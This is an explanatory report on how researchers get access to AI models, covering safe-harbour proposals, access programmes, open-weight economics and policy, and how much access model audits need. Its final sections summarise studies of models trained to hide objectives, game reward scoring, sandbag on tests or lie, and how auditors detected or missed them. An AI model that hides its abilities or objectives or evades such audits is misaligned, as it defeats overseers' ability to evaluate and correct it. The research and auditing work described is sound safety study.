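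Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues proposed a remedy with a legal and a technical part in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Companies would promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow rules on responsible disclosure, and would also promise not to close these people's accounts. Researchers need both promises, since a company that made only the legal one could still lock them out halfway through a study.

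Companies can reasonably object that anyone caught misusing a model would claim to be a researcher. Anthropic's report that fraudsters exploited educational and security research accounts supports this concern. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies could let an independent body, such as a university, decide who counts as a researcher, which would also stop companies from favouring friendly researchers. Alternatively, companies could keep their automatic suspensions but offer a fair and prompt appeal to people who can show what they were doing. An appeal is easier to introduce, but it helps researchers only after a suspension has stopped their study.

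In response to a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to academic research on model safety, though the limits of that protection remained unclear. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to support a copyright exemption for this kind of testing, mainly because it found that the obstacle was the companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

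A year later, Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues addressed what happens after someone finds a problem. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) borrows from software security, where researchers have long had standard ways to report bugs. It proposes a common form for reporting AI flaws. It also calls for every large developer to run a reporting programme that covers more than security bugs and protects the people who submit reports. A coordination centre would pass each report to all the companies it may concern, because a trick that works on one model often works on others, whose developers would otherwise hear of it late or never.

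The Fable 5 affair showed what can go wrong without such a system. There was no agreed way to rate how serious the Amazon finding was, and the government and Anthropic reached opposite conclusions about it. Anthropic has since begun to draft a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four points: how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how little effort an attack would take, and how easily others could find the technique. Going by Anthropic's description, the Amazon finding would score low on at least the first. Anthropic also opened a programme for jailbreaks of Fable 5 on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne.

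By the end of 2026, companies had adopted parts of both proposals on their own terms. Anthropic's new programme covers only cybersecurity jailbreaks of one model, so it doesn't accept reports of other flaws, such as the model giving worse medical advice to women. A severity scale written by the companies helps sort reports, but it doesn't protect the people who send them. Researchers still depend on each provider's own policy for that protection, and it is worth getting the provider's written consent before a study that will try to break its safeguards.

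### Access programmes compared

Some providers relax their rules for people they approve. The programmes differ in what they relax:

| Programme | Who qualifies | What they get | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's support for scientists | Verified principal investigators, who can add their teams; 10,000 scientists to start | Free standard seats on a Claude Team subscription; premium seats at $15 a month | Up to a year |
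| Claude Opus 3 by request | Anyone who can explain why the model would be valuable to them | A retired model on the API | Anthropic approves each request, and intends to do so liberally |
| Project Glasswing | Partners that Anthropic selects, in coordination with the US government | Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards than Fable 5 | Defensive cybersecurity |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | General models such as GPT-5.6 Sol for finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware and responding to incidents | Only work that the owner of the system has authorised |

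In August 2026, OpenAI introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and it recommends Blue for most defensive work. Hugging Face's log analysis is the kind of job OpenAI describes for Blue, but users need to have been approved before an emergency begins.

Both companies have also given out API credits. In 2025, OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offered up to $1,000 per project, and Anthropic had a similar scheme for research on AI safety. These offers change often, so applicants should check the current terms.

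None of the programmes in the table promises activations, log-probabilities or raw reasoning. They make access cheaper, less filtered or longer-lasting, but it remains close to black-box. The company also chooses which researchers get access to its model. That is harmless if they only use the model as a tool, for example to sort interview transcripts. If a study may embarrass the company, the researchers should disclose the arrangement and ask beforehand whether the company can end their access early.

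### A check before starting

A research group can go through the following questions in an afternoon. It is better to find any problems before applying for ethics approval than after running a pilot.

1. **Do the terms allow it?** Look for rules on training with outputs and on testing safeguards, and save a dated copy of the terms.
2. **Will the filters allow it?** Send the fifty most sensitive prompts first. If the provider blocks more than a few, apply for an access programme or choose an open-weight model.
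3. **How long will it take?** Divide the number of calls by the rate limit, and double the result to allow for errors and reruns.
4. **Does the method need something the API lacks?** Check temperature, log-probabilities, fine-tuning, readable reasoning and the ability to edit earlier turns, all for the exact model and API version.
5. **Can everyone on the team use it?** Check each member's country, any identity checks, and whether the provider's data retention fits what the team has promised its participants.
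6. **Will the model outlast peer review?** Suppose a team starts in January 2027 and expects reviewers to ask for more experiments in late October. Of the Claude models on sale in early December 2026, only Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic says it won't retire before 9 November 2027, are sure to last that long.
7. **What if access ends tomorrow?** Run a tenth of the study on an open-weight model at the start. If the provider then withdraws the closed model, the team has a working pipeline and a first idea of whether its finding holds elsewhere.

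## Who decides which open weights exist

Once a research group has downloaded a model, nobody can withdraw it. But the developer has already decided the model's training data, its size and what it refuses, and only the developer can decide whether to release a better version. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* describes how, when a developer publishes neither data nor code, its choices become the defaults for everyone who builds on the weights.

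A few developers make most of these choices. About 200 of the more than two million models on Hugging Face account for nearly half of all downloads. According to the newsletter Technically, by March 2026 about 70% of new models built from existing ones were based on Qwen, while Llama's share had fallen from about 40% to about 10%. If Alibaba made a mistake in Qwen's training data, the models built on Qwen could inherit it.

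### Who pays for the training, and why they release

A developer that gives away its weights can't charge for every use of them, because hosting companies can sell access to the same model. The money for training therefore usually comes from another business or from investors. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, gives most of the motives in this table:

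| Developer | Main source of money | What a release brings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | Chips | More developers who build on its hardware |
| IBM | Consulting and software | Customers for both |
| Alibaba | Online shopping and cloud computing | Customers for its cloud |
| Google | Advertising and cloud computing | Customers for its cloud |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | Investors | Users, and improvements made by outsiders |

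Nvidia also pays for other companies' open models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open-weight model in October 2026.

Start-ups have the least secure position, because they have no other business to pay for training. They have still raised large sums. Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026) puts DeepSeek's reported funding round at more than $7 billion and Moonshot's at about $2 billion. The Chinese government supports DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, partly through a national fund of about $8 billion. US export controls give Chinese firms a further reason to release their weights. They have fewer advanced chips, and outside developers can help make open models run efficiently, as GZERO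 Media explains.

All of these motives can change. A company that releases weights to attract attention has less reason to once it has customers, and by then every rival that hosts its models takes some of its revenue. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term future of open models as more a question of economics than of ability.

### What licences allow and what stays secret

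Many open-weight models are released under the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence. Both let anyone use, change and redistribute the models, even commercially, as long as they keep the legal notices. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* reports that 81% of Chinese open releases with more than 20 billion parameters have one of these licences, compared with 29% of American ones. Prominent American exceptions include OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4, which AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* lists under Apache 2.0.

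Licence terms for the largest Chinese models are becoming stricter. Moonshot set stricter conditions for Kimi K3 than for K2. Alibaba published the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under the Apache licence but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. Such a restriction rarely stops an academic study directly, but it can reduce the number of companies that host the model, and researchers who can't run a model that large themselves depend on those hosts.

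Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers model weights, so licences that rest on copyright are uncertain. The Linux Foundation has written a licence for models, OpenMDW-1.1, and in August 2026 it asked the Open Source Initiative to approve it. Until the law is clearer, a group that plans to publish a fine-tuned model should check that the licence under which it downloaded the base model permits redistribution, and save a copy of that licence.

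Licences don't describe how developers made their models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases in September 2026, and that none included the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Users of these models can't check the data for bias or copyrighted text.

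### Open weights and transparent companies

Stanford University (2025) distinguishes the openness of a model from the transparency of its developer, meaning how much the company discloses about its practices. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures transparency. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, covering topics such as where the training data came from, how large the model is and how people use it.

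The team scored one flagship model per company and asked the companies to submit reports. Seven did, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The team compiled the other six reports from public information, with an AI agent to catch documents it had missed. The highest and lowest scores, and those of the two Chinese companies, were:

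| Company | Model scored | Weights | Who prepared the report | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | IBM | 95 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | Open | Index team | 32 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | Index team | 26 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | Index team | 14 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | Index team | 14 |

The five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones on average, both overall and in every area the index covers. However, IBM's score of 95 contributes 19 points to the five-company average, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which are also open-weight developers, all finished in the bottom half of the table. Part of the advantage may also come automatically, because anyone who downloads a model can see its size and architecture, whereas Google, OpenAI and four other companies earned no points for basic information about their models.

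A company's score may depend more on who its customers are and whether it prepared its own report than on whether its weights are open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored above the mean, as did companies that prepared their own reports. IBM fits both descriptions. DeepSeek and Alibaba submitted no reports, so their scores reflect only what the index team could find.

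The mean score fell by 17 points in a year, to 41, but this exaggerates the decline because the team made several indicators harder to satisfy and added four companies with low scores. The nine companies it had also scored in 2024 average about 50 in the new edition. Some of them did become much less forthcoming by this measure, including Meta, which lost 29 points, and Mistral, which lost 37.

Developers have since replaced the models that were scored, so a researcher choosing a model now should check what the developer published about that version. The index is more useful as a warning that whether a company releases weights is a poor guide to how much it will disclose.

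### What fully open projects make possible

Fully open models mostly come from organisations that don't need to earn money from them. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, publishes its Olmo models with their training data, training code and evaluation methods. The ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models, described the Olmo models in November 2025 as fully open and mostly small. Olmo 3, released that month, has versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

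In September 2025, the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the country's national supercomputing centre released Apertus in two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages and published the means to rebuild that dataset.

When training data is public, researchers can search it for their test questions before they trust a score. They can also look for the source of an answer. Ai2's OlmoTrace tool finds passages in the training data that match parts of a model's response word for word. A match doesn't prove that the passage caused the response, but it can show that an apparently original answer was a quotation.

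Retraining gives stronger evidence. Suppose a model knows a surprising amount about a rare disease. A researcher can find every document that mentions the disease, train one small model with those documents and another without them, and compare the two. The computation that each model needs is roughly

operations = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, a realistic rate for one Nvidia H100 chip, that takes three and a half days. By the same calculation, training the larger Apertus model would take about 500 years on one chip. With public data, a university can therefore run small experiments, but rebuilding a large model still requires a supercomputer. A small experiment also can't show whether its findings hold for a large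 model.

### A few companies' release decisions

Researchers who want the strongest open weights depend on what a handful of companies decide to publish:

| Model | Developer | Launch | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 8 April 2026 | Not released |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | mid-November 2026 | Not released |

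Meta, whose Llama models made open weights popular, has changed course the most. It published Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model. RedMonk counted 96 days between the announcement of Llama 3.1 and the release of its weights, and Meta never released the weights of a larger model, Behemoth. Its flagship, Muse Spark, is closed. Meta still offers older open-weight models, but researchers who built their methods around Llama can't count on Meta to release the weights of a future flagship.

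Alibaba releases the weights of some Qwen models and keeps others closed. Qwen3-Max was already closed in 2025, as Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* noted, so a closed Qwen4-Max, whose launch Bloomberg reported, has a precedent. Researchers use Qwen more than any other open-weight family, mostly in sizes far below the flagship. Alibaba could keep releasing those small models for years without publishing another flagship.

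RedMonk found that the delay between launching a model and releasing its weights has generally grown longer, and that the reasons for it have shifted from safety reviews to business considerations. Moonshot's delays of 11 and 12 days are short, but a developer could easily withhold the weights for the months in which the model earns the most. An outsider can't tell a long delay from a decision never to publish.

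### How far open weights trail closed models

Researchers usually express the gap as a lag in time. On any day *d*,

lag = *d* − first day on which a public closed model scored at least as high as the best open-weight model available on day *d*

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which puts old and new models on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

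The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so figures from a release day are lower than the average over time. On 4 November, when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, the lag was 64 days, including the 12 days since Moonshot launched the model. At release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

The research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It combined many benchmarks into one score and averaged the lag across every day of that period. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, Epoch repeatedly drew random samples from its data and recalculated every model's score. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples.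 This rule is generous to open models, especially when data are scarce, because a wide margin of error makes it harder to show that the closed model is better. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose to six months.

Estimates also depend on what the tests measure:

| Source | What it measures | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka | General index, on 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
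| Epoch AI | General index, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of task that models can complete, to September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photos, September 2026 | about 7 months |

The two single-skill results, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, suggest that the general indexes hide larger gaps in particular skills. *How far behind are open models?* also found a larger gap on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on these and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Epoch thinks the makers of open models may tune them more aggressively to public tests. It also warns that closed laboratories hold back some of their best models, which makes the true gap larger than any of these figures.

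These comparisons mostly test large models on someone else's hardware, so few of them apply to a model that a university can run itself. On the general index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best one that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. For a group with one good graphics card, that 23-point gap matters more than the lag between flagship models.

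Forecasts of the gap differ. Mozilla estimated that the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would close a 4.4-month lag in about 11 months, because the lag is 0.8 of a closed-model doubling (4.4 / 5.5) and open models gain about 0.075 doublings a month (1/3.9 − 1/5.5). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that the lag of Chinese models could widen to nine months, because Chinese companies were losing access to rented chips and American ones had made distillation harder. Raschka's figure from a few days later doesn't yet show such a widening, but models released in early December began training well before the new limits.

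Interconnects adds a reason why a months-long gap may persist. Leading American laboratories pay very high prices for new training data and practice tasks, and the companies that follow them buy the same material later at a steep discount. This lets the followers stay close to the frontier cheaply but not overtake it.

### The dispute over limits

People who want limits on open weights point out that nobody can recall them once they are published. A company that runs its own model can notice misuse, close accounts and improve its filters, but a developer that has published the weights can't do this for copies that others run. Users can also remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model, as experts told CBS News in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

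Cybersecurity already provides an example of the danger. In October 2026, Epoch reported that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each. Defenders could use the same ability to decide which fixes are most urgent, so the finding alone doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more.

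Industry made the opposite case in Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published on 24 July, when the White House was considering action against Chinese models. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. They concede that developers lose control of weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. They still support publishing weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers, that reliance on a few closed providers creates single points of failure, and that outsiders can find flaws in a model they can inspect.

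In July, closed models refused to analyse an attack on Hugging Face's servers and an open-weight model analysed it instead, which supports the argument about defence. The argument about inspection is weaker than the comparison with open-source software suggests. Nobody can read weights the way programmers read source code, and a corrected model doesn't replace the copies already in use, whereas a software correction reaches most users through an update. The signatories also don't ask for training data to be released, and without it outsiders can test a model's behaviour but often can't explain it.

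Signing did not commit anyone to releasing anything. Google, OpenAI and Meta all signed while keeping their strongest models closed. Nvidia and Microsoft sell the chips and cloud services that open models run on.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent company not to sign. In a reply that Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei says that the company has never sought a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He accepts that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control. He disputes that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers. His counterexample is biology, where he fears an attack could take far less time to prepare than a vaccine.

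Amodei argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would prevent neither of the outcomes he fears. An authoritarian government could still train a dangerous model in secret, and the ban would probably not affect criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He proposes instead to keep advanced chips from China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He acknowledges that the tests would work only if China took part.

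The same test would affect open and closed models differently. A company whose closed model fails can add filters and sell it anyway, as Anthropic did when it put stronger safeguards on Claude Fable 5 than on Mythos 5. The developer of an open-weight model would have to train it differently or keep the weights private. The two sides therefore agree more on principle than on how dangerous a model must be before it fails.

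The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that Moonshot had left material about cyberattacks out of the model's training data. This reduced K3.1 Pro's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but Kimi K3 had scored only 33%. The omission therefore removed a small part of the ability that general progress had added.

### What Washington has restricted so far

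The US government has repeatedly considered acting against the Chinese developers and then held back. By June 2026, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration didn't go ahead because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models, which Moonshot denied, and suggested sanctions or a ban on use by US companies. Neither had been imposed by 15 October, according to Zhou.

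Congress has focused on the government's own use of Chinese models. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in the House on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using these models or buying software built on them, with exceptions that include security research. A section of the Senate's draft defence bill would keep models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and other Chinese companies out of the Defense Department. Both were still proposals in mid-October.

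The defence bill would also cover models substantially derived from the restricted ones, including through fine-tuning or distillation. It could apply to American models distilled from Chinese ones, such as Nvidia's latest Nemotron models. A research group that expects to work for the Defense Department should record which models it used to build or train its own.

On 16 November the Commerce Department acted on chips instead. Its new rule requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, and makes it harder to sell chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The rule could affect how many Chinese models appear, because it limits the hardware Chinese companies can use to train them, but it doesn't affect anyone who downloads those models.

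The security case for restrictions rests partly on tests of DeepSeek's models by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under common attacks on its safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, which suggests that the weakness comes from how DeepSeek trains its models rather than from their openness. The Manhattan Institute cites these results and adds that there is no public evidence of a backdoor planted by the Chinese state. Some of the centre's tests used downloaded weights, so critics of Chinese models have benefited from being able to inspect them.

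### Antitrust protection in exchange for scheduled releases

The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, wants to make the supply of American open weights more predictable. Leading laboratories have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, a legal protection that would let competitors cooperate against security threats and distillation. The institute proposes granting it on the condition that any laboratory using it releases capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after the models pass independent risk evaluations.

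A schedule would help researchers, who could plan a three-year project around the next release. But it would be difficult to find models that are good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and not so valuable that rivals could use them to catch up. The institute admits that few models may meet all three conditions. Raschka's figures suggest how hard this is for the most capable models. To beat Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December, Anthropic would have had to give away a model better than one it had started selling three months earlier. There is more room among smaller models, which are also the ones that most universities can run.

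The laboratories might also decline the offer if they expect to lose more revenue from the releases than they would gain from cooperation. If they accepted, the evaluators' approval would be final, unlike approval of a closed model, because nobody could withdraw the released weights if the evaluators had missed something. The evaluators would need to know how a model behaves after users have removed its safeguards, and they couldn't learn that by prompting it through an ordinary API.

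## Deciding how much access an evaluation needs

External evaluators have to tell the developer what access they need. Developers resist requests for deep access, but evaluators who ask for too little may spend weeks on tests that can't answer their question. Researchers who study these evaluations, which they often call audits, disagree about how much an auditor can learn from prompts and answers alone.

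### The argument that black-box access is too little

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only send prompts and read answers can't examine a model rigorously. As far as the public knew at the time, outside auditors of the leading closed models had little more than this kind of access.

A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so black-box testing can find failures but can't prove there are none. If an auditor sends *n* random prompts from ordinary use and sees no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. After 10,000 prompts without a failure, the rate could still be about 0.03%, or 300 failures per million prompts. This bound doesn't cover people who search for failures on purpose, or backdoors, which are activated by hidden triggers that ordinary prompts don't contain.

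Casper and colleagues add that black-box auditors can't test a model separately from its filters. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

White-box access lets auditors use gradients, which show how small changes to an input would change the output, to search systematically for inputs that make the model fail. They can also fine-tune the model to see whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it, and look for evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model adapts its answers to the user's politics. Prompting alone can only produce examples, but an auditor with access to the model's activations, its internal values, can train a classifier to predict from them whether the user seems conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics,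 although the classifier may just be a poor one.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have what they call outside-the-box access, meaning documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. This helps auditors choose better tests and trace a problem to its source.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call black-box access the minimum needed for an informative audit. They point out that black-box results show how the system would behave in use. This is compatible with the argument for deeper access, but it doesn't settle which audits need it. Casper and colleagues mostly address that question by listing the techniques that each kind of access makes possible, which doesn't show how much better auditors do with those techniques.

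### Audits of models with planted secrets

To measure that, researchers train a model to have a secret and then give auditors different kinds of access to it.

In a 2025 auditing game, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that teams with access to the weights and training data found it, while the team that failed had only API access.

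In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives", three teams with access to a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, and a fourth team with only API access did not. This is weak evidence that deeper access helps. If one team was bound to fail for unrelated reasons, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the API team. The three successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. A team that can search the training data might hardly need the weights.

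*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether auditors can catch models that sandbag, or hide their abilities during a test. One team trained five models, two of which sandbagged on some tasks, and added harmless quirks such as double negatives to cause false alarms. A second team tried to identify the sandbaggers using prompts, transcripts and probes, which here were small classifiers trained on activations to detect deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, fewer than the 2.5 that coin tosses would average.

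One of the sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model so closely that its mistakes looked natural, and the black-box methods failed to detect it. The probes did better, but the quirks also triggered them.

In a second phase the auditors could also fine-tune the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Fine-tuning on a single correct example of a task restored a sandbagger's full performance on that task, but it also improved some of the models that weren't sandbagging, so it didn't reliably tell them apart. An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be doesn't need to tell them apart, and can fine-tune the model before testing it. Error rates can't be estimated from one team of auditors and so few models, and models that sandbag for their own reasons may resist fine-tuning better than these did.

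Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, whose result favoured black-box methods. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them all not to confess. An AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

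| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

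Without the helper model, the three black-box tools did no better than ordinary chat. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit and slightly lowered it on the hardest. Trying to make the models more honest hurt the audits most, because the altered models reported faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

In one case, the agent failed to use good white-box evidence. The model it was investigating cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. A tool that breaks activations into recognisable concepts pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might get more from the same tool, so the ranking of tools may not hold for stronger agents or human experts.

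The successful tools also need more access than a normal API provides. To make a model continue plain text or write the user's message, the auditor must control the exact text the model receives, including the markers that separate speakers, which chat APIs usually add automatically. An auditor of a closed model could gain a lot by asking for control of the raw prompt, which is much easier for a developer to grant than access to activations.

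### Varying access, queries and computing together

Goyal and colleagues argue that the debate over access neglects auditors' need for data and computing power. Their experiments vary all three. The "auditor" in each experiment is a probe, a small neural network that they train on examples with known answers and then test on new ones. They measure data as the number of queries and computing power as the number of parameters in the probe.

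| | Fairness | Swapped answers | Lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question | How far apart are a model's average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's answer to a different input? | Is this reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Access, from least to most | Yes/no prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | The same | Reply text, summary of log-probabilities, six hidden layers |
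| Number of queries | 4–100 for each estimated gap | 1–1,400 for each classifier | 100–3,000 transcripts for each language model |
| Probe size in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | about 1,200 to 30,000 |

A hidden layer is one of the steps between a model's input and its output. Hidden layers were added in order to the information the probes already had, starting with the layer nearest the output.

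**Fairness.** The measure is the average error of the estimated gap, which can lie between 0 and 1. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, but more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small effect of access makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which any auditor who can query the model sees.

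Without a trained probe, the number of queries such an audit needs depends on how precise the estimate must be. If an auditor sends *n* queries, half for each group, and the model answers yes about half the time, the estimated gap between the groups has a standard error of about 1/√*n*. The standard error is about 0.10 with 100 queries, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 10,000.

A lender could hide that its model rejects an applicant by swapping in the model's answer for a slightly different applicant. Goyal and colleagues measured how well a probe detects dishonest answers by AUROC, the probability that it gives a random dishonest answer a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

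With only the yes/no prediction, the probes stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. On average, adding the raw score raised this by 0.08, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by a further 0.06. Adding the middle layer then made almost no difference, and adding the layer nearest the input raised it by another 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

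The value of access also depended on how clever the cheating was. In this experiment, the developer chose a substitute input that the model was equally confident about. In an easier version, the developer chose the nearest input with the opposite answer, and the raw score alone exposed nearly every swap.

To test lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used existing transcripts in which a model says whether a statement is true. In some transcripts, the model had instructions to deceive the user. The probe received the question and the reply but not those instructions. Access to hidden layers helped most. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the probe's score on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

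### When more queries can replace access

Goyal and colleagues present their results as level curves. A level curve joins the combinations of resources that give the same score, as a contour line on a map joins points of the same height. If a curve includes both little access with many queries and more access with few queries, an auditor can trade access for queries and get the same score.

With Mistral, for example, a probe that used the reply text, log-probabilities and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.883. A probe that also used the hidden layer nearest the output scored 0.884 with 180 transcripts. Adding that layer therefore gave practically the same score with about one-seventeenth as many transcripts.

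The rate of exchange differs from model to model. These are average scores for the largest probes:

| Model | Text only, 3,000 transcripts | Text and log-probabilities, 3,000 transcripts | Text, log-probabilities and one hidden layer, 100 transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Gemma | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| Llama | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 |
| Qwen | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 |

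With log-probabilities, 3,000 transcripts made up for the missing layer on Mistral and Gemma but not on Llama or Qwen. With text alone, they didn't make up for it on any of the four models. Auditors of GPT-6 Astra would have only text, because its public API returns no log-probabilities.

Queries can replace further access only if the outputs contain the information the audit needs. Auditors can measure a fairness gap entirely from outputs, but outputs give only partial evidence of a lie. If the output is just a yes or no, auditors can't detect a swapped input from it, however many queries they run.

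An auditor who asks for "the first hidden layer" should say whether they are counting from the input or the output. For lies, the layer nearest the output provided nearly all the benefit, except on Mistral, where layers further from the output helped too. For swapped answers, the layer nearest the input also mattered, probably because it retains details of the input that later layers lose. For fairness, no layer mattered much. The probes received the layers in a fixed order, so the results show what each layer adds to those already provided, not how well a layer deep inside a language model would work alone.

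The probes scored highly only on the kind of lie they were trained on. With all the layers and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on that kind and 0.67 on others. One of the other kinds was choosing a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question after the user had revealed a harmful purpose. On these lies, the Llama and Mistral probes scored 0.49 and 0.47 with full access, no better than guessing, and 0.57 and 0.56 with only text and log-probabilities. The extra access probably let the probes overfit to the lies in their training data. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of deception to expect should therefore not rely on a probe, whatever access the developer provides.

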